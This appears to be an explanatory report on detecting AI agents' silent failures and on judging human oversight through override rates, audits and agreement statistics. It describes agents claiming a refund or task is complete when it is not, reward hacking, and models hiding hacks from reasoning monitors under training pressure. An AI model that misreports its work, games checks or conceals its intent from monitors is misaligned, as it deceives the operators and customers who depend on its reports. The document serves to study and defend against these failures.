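An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. This approach is useful because successful runs are easier to collect than labelled failures. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested it on two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They described each run with 16 features, including the number of steps, the tools used, the time taken and the amount of text processed.

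XGBoost combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled normal and anomalous runs. It correctly classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the research-writing runs. SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs and needs no labelled failures, correctly classified 96% and 90%, respectively.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch false success. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, recorded an error, or left the path an expert had defined. The number of steps and tool calls therefore affected the label and was also an input for detection. Anomalies also made up about 62% of the stock-market runs, a far higher share than most operators would see. The anomalies that both detectors missed were mostly short runs that left the expert's path without errors or repetition. A refund agent that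 closes the ticket without issuing the refund would produce this kind of run.

#### SILENT-Bench and the value of counting steps

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked how much of a detector's apparent performance comes from simple patterns, such as failed runs being longer. Their dataset, SILENT-Bench, uses the airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. In the main detection test, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

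| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations of the agent's model | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated steps | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| An LLM judge's confidence that the run failed (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 |

Counting steps beat every other method except the one that reads internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its next output. A sophisticated detector with a reported AUROC of 0.70 may therefore be measuring only run length. Length isn't a reliable signal across tasks, however. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter.

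The activation monitor works in three stages. It first records the activations just before each step of the successful runs and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers. For step t of a new run, with activations h, it then computes an average distance from normal:

z(t) = √[ (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

The run's score is its largest z(t), so one very unusual step is enough to make the whole run suspect. The method needs access to the model's internals, so teams that use a closed model through an API can't use it.

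SILENT-Bench uses "silent failure" more broadly than an operator might, since many of its failed runs end with the agent openly handing the customer to a person. Naagarajan and Streif also tested a harder set of 73 failures that excluded every run with a tool error. On that set, the activation monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is only slightly better than chance.

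The same crude regularities affect tools that try to name the step where a run went wrong. On three groups of SILENT-Bench runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because when an agent simply stopped early, the labelling convention placed the failure at the point where it gave up. Only 11% of the 596 failures contained a step that replay confirmed had made success impossible.

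### Small trained classifiers

Advani's study of false success also tested ways to detect it. The simplest classifiers count the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message, give more weight to distinctive ones, and learn which combinations separate false successes from real ones. They need verified examples of both to train on.

Advani tested classifiers on tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training data. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, had an AUROC of 0.85, and XGBoost had 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, the classifiers used the sequence of app calls instead of text, and XGBoost reached 0.95. The strongest sign of false success on AppWorld was a run that read a lot of data and then reported completion without changing anything.

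Advani used phrases in the closing message to label the tau2-bench failures, so a classifier given the same message might just relearn the labelling rule. But hiding the 30 most telling words lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier given everything except the closing message did nearly as well as one given only that message. The AppWorld result is stronger evidence because neither its labels nor its inputs depend on the agent's prose.

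The classifiers learn which patterns have tended to accompany failure rather than checking whether the refund exists, and these patterns differ from one business to another. When Advani trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or vice versa, the AUROC fell to about 0.67 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, logistic regression recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Classifiers trained on agents from 2024 reached at most 0.73 on the newer agents. A company that uses such a classifier has to keep verifying some outcomes so that it can retrain the classifier when the agent changes.

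### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training data and can explain its verdict, which makes it the easiest detector to install. Advani gave five judge models about 200 tau2-bench runs, of which roughly 95 were false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge worked under five conditions:

- It read the full trajectory.
- It read the trajectory without the closing message.
- It had a checklist of five completion criteria.
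- It saw only the customer's requests and the tool results.
- It had instructions to go through the conversation turn by turn.

The AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score when it couldn't see the closing message. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini peaked at 0.57 and 0.55. The judges did no better when given the benchmark's own task specification, which even the agents hadn't seen, so missing task information doesn't explain the poor results.

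Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence. A second test paired failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted the problem. A judge that checked the outcome should have given both similar scores, but the judges rated the run with the admission as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs.

Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and judges did no better on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message. The judges there seemed to take a long series of calls as a sign that the work was finished.

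#### Telling the judge to check each step

Mohammadi's refund desk shows what a judge can do with better instructions. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, first saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It couldn't detect faults in four categories because none of them changed the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct versions of the runs, where the request and reply were identical, just as often.

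Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault

The result for those four categories was zero. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, a paired discrimination of 1.

The judge still hardly checked the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented sentences to some replies, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge caught one of the four sentences every time and the other three once in 42 attempts. In another small test, a model rather than a script ran the refund desk, and the step-checking judge caught only 6 of 13 failed runs. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written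 a reply that read as if the issue were resolved.

This helps reconcile the two studies. A judge can reliably detect a missing eligibility check when given the written procedure, but catching a false success is a different task because the judge must detect that a fluent claim is unsupported. Mohammadi didn't test a judge whose only task was to compare each claim in the reply with the tool results. That would be the obvious next experiment.

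#### Newer judges

Both studies used models that are weak by late-2026 standards. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on recordings of people doing long computer tasks. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair then matched each instruction with a competent recording of the wrong task.

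On the 528 hardest cases, GPT-5.5 did best. It rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings and accepted 72% of the valid ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76%. On the easier cases, the three scored between 86% and 95%. GPT-5.5 improved from 69% to 81% on the hard cases when it could search the recording with tools, but the open model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 78% to 70%.

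Current judges are clearly useful, but this benchmark doesn't test them on the agents' closing claims of success that misled older judges, because people made its recordings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did use agents' runs, and the best judges were right in 88% to 95% of cases on each of five sets of phone tasks. Judges sometimes rejected finished work because the change, such as deleting a database item, left no visible trace. A judge that can't query the payment provider may well make the same mistake with a refund.

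### How many flags would be right

Advani also compared the detectors at a fixed amount of human review. When each detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the XGBoost classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

Comparing the classifier's 72% with the judge's 13% is unfair because the judge's test set had a much higher share of false successes. About 95 of its 200 runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have caught only 20 of them, or 21%. The classifier's results imply that about 7% of the runs in its test set were false successes, so a perfect detector could have caught them all by flagging a tenth. The classifier still looks better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes, but the gap is much smaller, at 0.83 against 0.64.

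Its 50% precision also depends on that mix. If the classifier flags 10% of runs and half the flags are wrong, false alarms make up 5% of all runs. Correct runs make up 93%, so the false-alarm rate is 5 / 93, or about 5.4%.

In the example shop, 300 of the 9,800 claimed refunds are false successes. The same classifier flags 0.72 × 300 = 216 of them, along with 0.054 × 9,500, or about 510, of the correct refunds. Its precision is 216 / 726, or about 30%. This is lower than before only because false successes are rarer in the shop.

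| False successes among 9,800 claims | True flags | False flags (approx.) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686 (7%) | 494 | 490 | 50% |
| 300 (3.1%) | 216 | 510 | 30% |
| 98 (1%) | 71 | 520 | 12% |

A precision of 30% is still useful. Reading the 726 flagged tickets takes about 120 hours at ten minutes each and turns up 216 unpaid customers, while reading the same number of tickets drawn at random would turn up about 22. The other 84 false successes are among the unflagged tickets, and the shop will learn about them only if it checks some of those too.

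Recall may be lower than 72% for new kinds of request. If the scores of faulty and correct runs follow bell curves of equal width, 72% recall at a 5.4% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, which is what XGBoost scored when the same tasks could appear in both training and test data. The AUROC for unseen tasks was 0.83, which would correspond to a recall of about 40% at the same false-alarm rate. The shop would then get 120 true flags, and precision would fall to 19%.

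Stronger detectors also have low precision when failures are rare. A judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on the hard AgentHorizon cases would catch 270 of the 300 false successes but also flag about 2,680 correct refunds, for a precision of 9%. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their activation monitor, set to flag 10% of good runs, would have a precision of 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

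A small test can make a checker look more reliable than it is. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the judge's flags could be correct.

### When a detector becomes a training target

All these figures may not hold if developers use the detector's output to train the agent, because the agent's behaviour then depends on the detector. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that score well, so the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

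An automatic monitor can flag suspect runs by reading the model's written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that such a monitor could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. They also warned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

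Later evidence from Google supports this warning. The company analysed a training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

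A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The first run was small and did not lead to a production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

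A shop that never trains a model can create a milder version of the same pressure if its staff keep rewriting the agent's instructions until the classifier flags fewer tickets. The new agent may issue more refunds, or it may just phrase its failures differently. In a preliminary experiment, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style. The rewording alone changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in about 20% to 25% of cases, although the tasks had still failed. The shop can check whether the agent is issuing more refunds by comparing payment records before and after each change to the instructions.

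## What approval and override rates can and cannot show

A detector only picks out tickets. A person still decides what to do with each one, and the shop needs to know how well they decide. The easiest evidence to collect is the log of verdicts, which gives the override rate and its complement, the approval rate. Both rates are easy to misread. If a reviewer approves 98.4% of the agent's claimed refunds, the agent may be very reliable, or the reviewer may have stopped opening the payment records.

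### Choosing what to count

An override rate depends on what an organization chooses to count in the numerator and the denominator. The denominator can be single actions, plans the agent submits before starting, or finished tasks. The numerator can be only outright rejections, or it can also include edits, interruptions while the agent is working, and reversals after approval.

Suppose staff must review each step of 1,000 refunds before it runs. Each refund has four steps, so staff see 4,000 prompts. They reject one step in each of 80 refunds and edit one step in each of 120 others. A supervisor later reverses 30 refunds that staff had approved unchanged.

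| What the shop counts | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected actions | 80 / 4,000 | 2% |
| Rejected or edited actions | 200 / 4,000 | 5% |
| Refunds with a rejected action | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Refunds with a rejected or edited action | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| The same, plus later reversals | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |

The rejection rate also changes when fewer steps require approval. If staff set two of the four steps to run without approval, and they had never rejected either one, the number of prompts drops to 2,000 and the rejection rate doubles to 4%, even though staff review the remaining steps just as they did before.

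Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often remove prompts in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Any approval rate for Claude Code therefore covers only the prompts that users have not removed.

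### One equation, three unknowns

Even a carefully defined override rate combines three quantities: the share of items that are faulty (p), the share of faulty items that the reviewer overrides (the *catch rate*, c), and the share of correct items that the reviewer overrides (the *false override rate*, f).

Among N items, p·N are faulty, and the reviewer overrides c·p·N of them. The other (1 − p)·N are correct, and the reviewer overrides f·(1 − p)·N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

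override rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f

The shop observes only the left-hand side. Suppose its reviewer goes through all 9,800 claimed refunds and overrides 155, or 1.6%. Very different situations can produce that rate.

| Faulty refunds | Catch rate | False override rate | Catches + false overrides | Faulty refunds that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 1% | 60 + 95 = 155 | 240 |
| about 64 | 90% | 1% | 58 + 97 = 155 | about 6 |
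| 300 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5 + 150 = 155 | 295 |
| 0 | – | 1.6% | 0 + 155 = 155 | 0 |

The careless reviewer in the first row misses 240 unpaid customers, and the good reviewer in the second misses about six. The reviewer in the third row rejects tickets at random.

Watching the rate over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reviewer used to catch 60% of 300 faulty refunds a month, with the same 1% false override rate. That produced 275 overrides and let 120 faulty refunds through. Overrides then fall to 155 a month. If the agent has improved and only about 97 refunds are faulty, about 39 now get through. If the reviewer's catch rate has instead dropped to 20%, 240 do. The override count is the same in both cases, so a manager could mistake the reviewer's decline for an improvement in the agent.

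#### What the totals do settle

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) studies a similar problem in systems where one language model revises another's answers, or its own. It cites a published test in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 maths problems right before a round of self-correction and 183 right afterward. Nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the totals show only that the model fixed between 0 and 9 of them and made between 8 and 17 correct ones wrong.

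The shop can work out limits in the same way once it knows how many refunds are faulty. With 300 faulty refunds and 155 overrides, the reviewer caught at most 155, so at least 145 got through. An override rate below the fault rate proves that the reviewer is missing faulty refunds, but a rate above it proves very little, because the reviewer may have overridden correct refunds.

Reitich also works out when revision does more good than harm, and the condition carries over to review if a mistaken override turns a good refund into a bad one, for instance because staff pay the customer twice. Review then reduces the number of bad outcomes only if

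c > f × (1 − p) / p

With 300 faulty refunds among 9,800, the multiplier (1 − p) / p is 9,500 / 300, or about 32. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 1% of correct refunds therefore has to catch about 32% of the faulty ones to stop as many bad refunds as they disrupt good ones. The reviewer in the table's first row catches 60 and disrupts 95. This comparison may be too harsh, since many mistaken overrides lead only to a second look at the payment record. Still, telling reviewers to reject more is a risky way to raise a low override rate when most of the work is correct.

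### What a random audit adds

In a *random audit*, an auditor carefully checks items drawn at random, whether or not a detector or reviewer flagged them. The auditor should not see the reviewer's verdict, because it could sway the result.

A single random sample of 400 claimed refunds, as described earlier, gives a rough estimate of the fault rate but a much rougher one of the reviewer's catch rate. If the sample contained 12 faulty refunds and the reviewer had overridden two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 5% to 45%.

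The shop learns more per hour of auditing if it audits overrides and approvals separately. At ten minutes a ticket, checking all 155 overrides takes about 26 hours, and checking a random 400 of the 9,645 approvals takes another 67.

The overrides alone would not separate the careless reviewer from the good one. The first reviewer's 155 overrides contain 60 real catches and the second's contain 58, so both look equally discerning. The difference lies in the approvals. In the careless reviewer's pile, a sample of 400 would contain about ten faulty refunds. Scaled up, that is

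10 / 400 × 9,645 ≈ 241 faulty refunds missed

and the catch rate comes out at 60 / (60 + 241), or 20%. Sampling error puts the number missed between about 130 and 440, and hence the catch rate between 12% and 31%.

A sample of 400 of the good reviewer's approvals has about a 75% chance of containing no faulty refunds. If the shop finds none, the fault rate among the approvals could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean 72 missed refunds. The catch rate is therefore probably at least 58 / (58 + 72), or 45%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the shop can tell which reviewer it has.

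When faults are rare, a random sample must be very large to be likely to contain any. An organization can measure reviewers' catch rate more directly by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in the review queue.

### When the auditor makes mistakes too

An audit of missing refunds can rely on payment records. An audit of whether the shop's policy allowed each refund relies on somebody's judgement, and that person will sometimes be wrong. Let q be the share of audited items that the auditor marks as faulty, a the auditor's own catch rate, and b the share of correct items that the auditor wrongly marks. The override-rate formula applies to auditors as well as reviewers:

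q = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If the shop knows a and b, it can solve for the true fault rate:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges from the same identity, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates, as we do here.

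Suppose an auditor catches 90% of faulty refunds and wrongly marks 2% of correct ones as faulty. If the auditor flags 47 of 1,000 refunds, or 4.7%, the corrected fault rate is (4.7 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 3.1%. Without the correction, the shop would estimate about 460 faulty refunds a month instead of 300.

When faults are rare, the correction depends heavily on b, the auditor's false-alarm rate. If b were 1%, the same 47 marks would imply a fault rate of 4.2%, and if it were 3%, they would imply 2.0%. To use the formula, the shop therefore needs a calibration set of items whose correct verdicts it already knows, including plenty of fault-free items.

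*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of such a set. The paper corrected the output of a classifier that judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers' reports on scientific papers were similar. In calibration, the classifier correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its three errors on dissimilar pairs give a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but with so few examples the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

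That much uncertainty might be tolerable when estimating how common a widespread trait is, but it would make an estimate for the shop's refunds useless. A checker with those error rates would mark about 5.8% of the refunds as faulty. Correcting that figure with a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a fault rate above 5%, while correcting it with 9% gives a fault rate below zero. The paper accounted for this uncertainty by recomputing its estimate 10,000 times, each time with a new random draw of the papers and of the two error rates, and reporting the spread.

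#### Weak checkers and borrowed error rates

The denominator, a − b, is Youden's J, a standard summary of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that marks faulty and correct items equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable as J shrinks, because the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J². When J is small, the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one, according to earlier work that Fiedler cites.

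A shop with a complacent reviewer therefore cannot reliably estimate its fault rate from the monthly override count, even if it knows the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate approximately. For the careless reviewer, J is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The formula gives the correct answer, 300 faulty refunds, with a false override rate of exactly 1%, but it gives about 540 with a rate of 0.5% and about 43 with a rate of 1.5%.

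A reviewer's error rates can also change with the work being reviewed. In one of Fiedler's tests, an LLM judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, with a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Calibrating the judge on one model's answers and using the result for both produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. The shop would run the same risk if it measured its auditor's error rates on last year's agent and applied them to a new one that writes more convincing messages.

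#### When the checker reports nothing

Correction can't help when the checker flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) ran generated conversations through a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100, the automatic gate marked none as failing, but people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

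The cause was partly misfiling. In 125 of 220 conversations, the LLM judge that produced the quality scores noted a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

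A human approval log can lose information in the same way. A reviewer who types "odd, no payment record?" into a comment box and then clicks "approve" has noticed the fault, but the ticket still counts as sound in the override rate.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is the best-documented case of people supervising an agent at scale. In its original default mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

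Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic had a reason to favour that reading, because its post announced a product that replaces the prompts with an automatic check, but the reading may still be right. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a planted dangerous command, which is better evidence of reflexive approval than any approval rate.

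The same rejection rate can result from almost any level of attention. Suppose one approval prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command. Users who catch every dangerous command and reject 2% of safe ones will reject about 3% of prompts overall, as will users who catch a tenth of the dangerous commands and reject 2.9% of the safe ones.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, although it means that the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have grown careless, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users most inclined to reject commands may have switched to another mode and left the sample.

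Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The contrast with 3% suggests that the same people can be demanding when the question seems worth their time. But the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention, because a plan offers many more things to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a change.

The figures also use different units. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of being rejected, a session with 50 prompts would have a 78% chance of containing at least one rejection. Rejections probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but users who reject 3% of actions could still object to something in a large share of their sessions.

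#### Complacency, or a different way of supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. On its own, this increase looks like growing complacency.

Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they learn the tool. Beginners approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

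Comparing the study's increases in auto-approval and interruptions means little, because auto-approval is measured as a share of sessions and interruptions as a share of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less optimistic, concluding from the study that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. That is fair in percentage points, since auto-approval rose by more than 20 and interruptions by four, but both rates roughly doubled.

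Auto-approval also changes how users object, which is a larger problem for the optimistic reading that more interruptions mean closer oversight. Suppose a user objects to the agent's actions nine times in 100 turns. With approval prompts on, the user might reject four prompts and interrupt five times. With auto-approval, there are no prompts to reject, so all nine objections are interruptions. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though the user is just as watchful as before.

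Users also interrupt for many reasons other than catching a fault. Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners toward step-by-step approval.

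The interruption data count against the bleakest view, that experienced users start the agent and ignore it. But they don't show how many faults went by without an interruption. To estimate that, someone would have to check the work in a random sample of uninterrupted, auto-approved turns.

### What hospitals learned by checking the overrides

Medical researchers have done this kind of checking for years. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and a doctor overrides the warning by prescribing the drug anyway. A doctor who has stopped reading the warnings overrides nearly all of them, so a high override rate is suspicious in hospitals. In the refund shop, a low rate is suspicious because a reviewer who has stopped reading the tickets approves nearly all of them.

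Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Inappropriate overrides appear to be linked to more harm. In one intensive-care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or possible adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

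A hospital's override rate does not show whether its overrides are appropriate, as two studies of alerts about patients with poor kidney function illustrate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 78% of such alerts, and that only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) were appropriate. At a Boston hospital, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence, doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts suggesting a changed dose, and researchers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. The Boston doctors had the higher override rate but made far better decisions, mainly because the software was usually wrong.

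Recorded reasons don't show whether an approval or override was appropriate either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), doctors' most common reason for overriding a drug-interaction alert was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Reviewers still judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed whether the doctors did the monitoring. A mandatory "reason for approval" field in the refund shop could likewise collect reasons that nobody has verified.

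#### A 92% success rate that hides missed warnings

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged each alert and the doctor's response to it.

| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately | Undecided |
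|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92%, and 340 of their 355 overrides were justified. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and the doctors overrode 15 of those, so their equivalent of a catch rate was 13 / 28, or 46%. The overall figure is high because almost all the alerts were easy cases, and a refund reviewer's "accuracy" would be high for the same reason. The 46% is imprecise because it is based on only 28 alerts, and it doesn't describe the whole hospital because the researchers deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override.

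The study also shows that counting later reversals can raise the override rate substantially. The researchers chose 182 of the 382 cases because the software's log showed that the doctor had accepted the alert. They counted an alert as overridden if the doctor ordered the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours. The log showed 200 overrides and the final count was 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were in fact overrides. An earlier study of the same hospital's system, which used only the log, found an override rate of 62%, compared with 93% here. The choice of alerts and a new alert database may explain part of that difference.

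#### Looking for variation

Override rates are often used as a proxy for *alert fatigue*, the tendency to dismiss warnings because there are too many. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They have not yet tested this measure, which would require repeated audits.

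Their paper also describes a simpler test, which compares override rates across kinds of alert. People who override every kind at about the same high rate have probably stopped distinguishing between them, whereas different rates suggest at least some judgement, good or bad. Here, the gap between 3% of prompts and 39% of plans is evidence against Claude Code users approving everything blindly, although it doesn't show how carefully they review the prompts.

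The shop can apply the same idea with the classifier from its automatic checks, which flags 726 tickets containing 216 of the 300 faulty refunds. The shop must hide the flags from the reviewer, who might otherwise simply follow them.

| Reviewer | Overrides among flagged tickets | Overrides among unflagged tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly overrides 1% | 27% | 1.8% |
| Catches 20%, wrongly overrides 1% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
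| Rejects at random | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Equal rates in the two groups would be a strong warning sign, and the shop could check for it every month without auditing any tickets. The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds flagged and unflagged faults equally easy to spot. If the classifier flags only the obvious faults, the attentive reviewer's advantage will look larger than it is.

### How far competent reviewers agree

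Every catch rate depends on someone's judgment about which items were faulty, so it matters whether a second competent person would judge them the same way. The share of items on which two people agree is a misleading measure of this when faults are rare.

Suppose two auditors read the same 400 refunds and each marks 12 as faulty, but only six refunds are marked by both. They disagree on 12 refunds and agree on the other 388, a high agreement rate of 97%. But they agree on only six of the 18 refunds that at least one of them marked.

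Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Each auditor marks 3% of refunds as faulty and 97% as correct. If they chose which refunds to mark as faulty at random, they would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.2% of refunds. Their observed agreement is 97.0%, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

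If a reviewer who approves everything replaces one of the auditors, the two still agree on 388 of 400 refunds, or 97%, but chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0. A high rate of agreement with experts therefore does not rule out complacency. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of LLM judges, whose developers usually report agreement with human ratings instead of the share of real defects that the judge finds.

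Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common faults are. Take two auditors who each catch 90% of faults and wrongly mark 2% of correct items, and whose mistakes are independent. If half the items are faulty, their kappa is 0.78. If 3% are faulty, it is 0.51, even though the auditors' skill hasn't changed. The shop therefore shouldn't compare its auditors' kappa with a figure from a test set that contains far more faults.

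This may explain part of the large difference in reviewer agreement between hospital studies. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 for whether an override was appropriate. Park and colleagues reported 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well. Only 7% of their alerts were relevant, which pulls kappa down. But their software also didn't record doctors' reasons, so the panel had to reconstruct each decision from the patient's file. The panel settled its disagreements by discussion, and a different panel might not have identified the same 15 missed warnings.

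This kind of disagreement limits what a score against an expert can show. A perfect reviewer would agree with an auditor only as often as the auditor was right. If the auditor misjudges 5% of refunds, the perfect reviewer scores 95%, and a reviewer who makes all the same mistakes as the auditor scores 100%. Two people who read only the agent's closing message could agree almost completely and miss every customer whose refund was never paid.

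The payment provider's data can settle whether a refund was paid, but two competent people may read the same ticket and still disagree about whether the policy allowed it. The shop can keep such disputes visible by counting them separately. Suppose an audit finds 12 refunds that clearly broke the policy and 12 more on which the auditors disagree, and the reviewer overrode nine of the first group and three of the second. The catch rate, meaning the share of faulty refunds that the reviewer overrode, is 75% on the clear cases alone. With the disputed refunds included, it could be anywhere from 43% to 80%, depending on which of them were really faulty.

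## Why reviewers stop looking closely

A reviewer's catch rate can be low for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A break helps a tired reviewer, but not one who approves tickets out of habit or has forgotten the refund policy. Psychologists studied most of these causes in control rooms, cockpits and X-ray departments long before anyone reviewed an AI agent's work, and a few experiments have now studied people who supervise agents.

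### Rare faults

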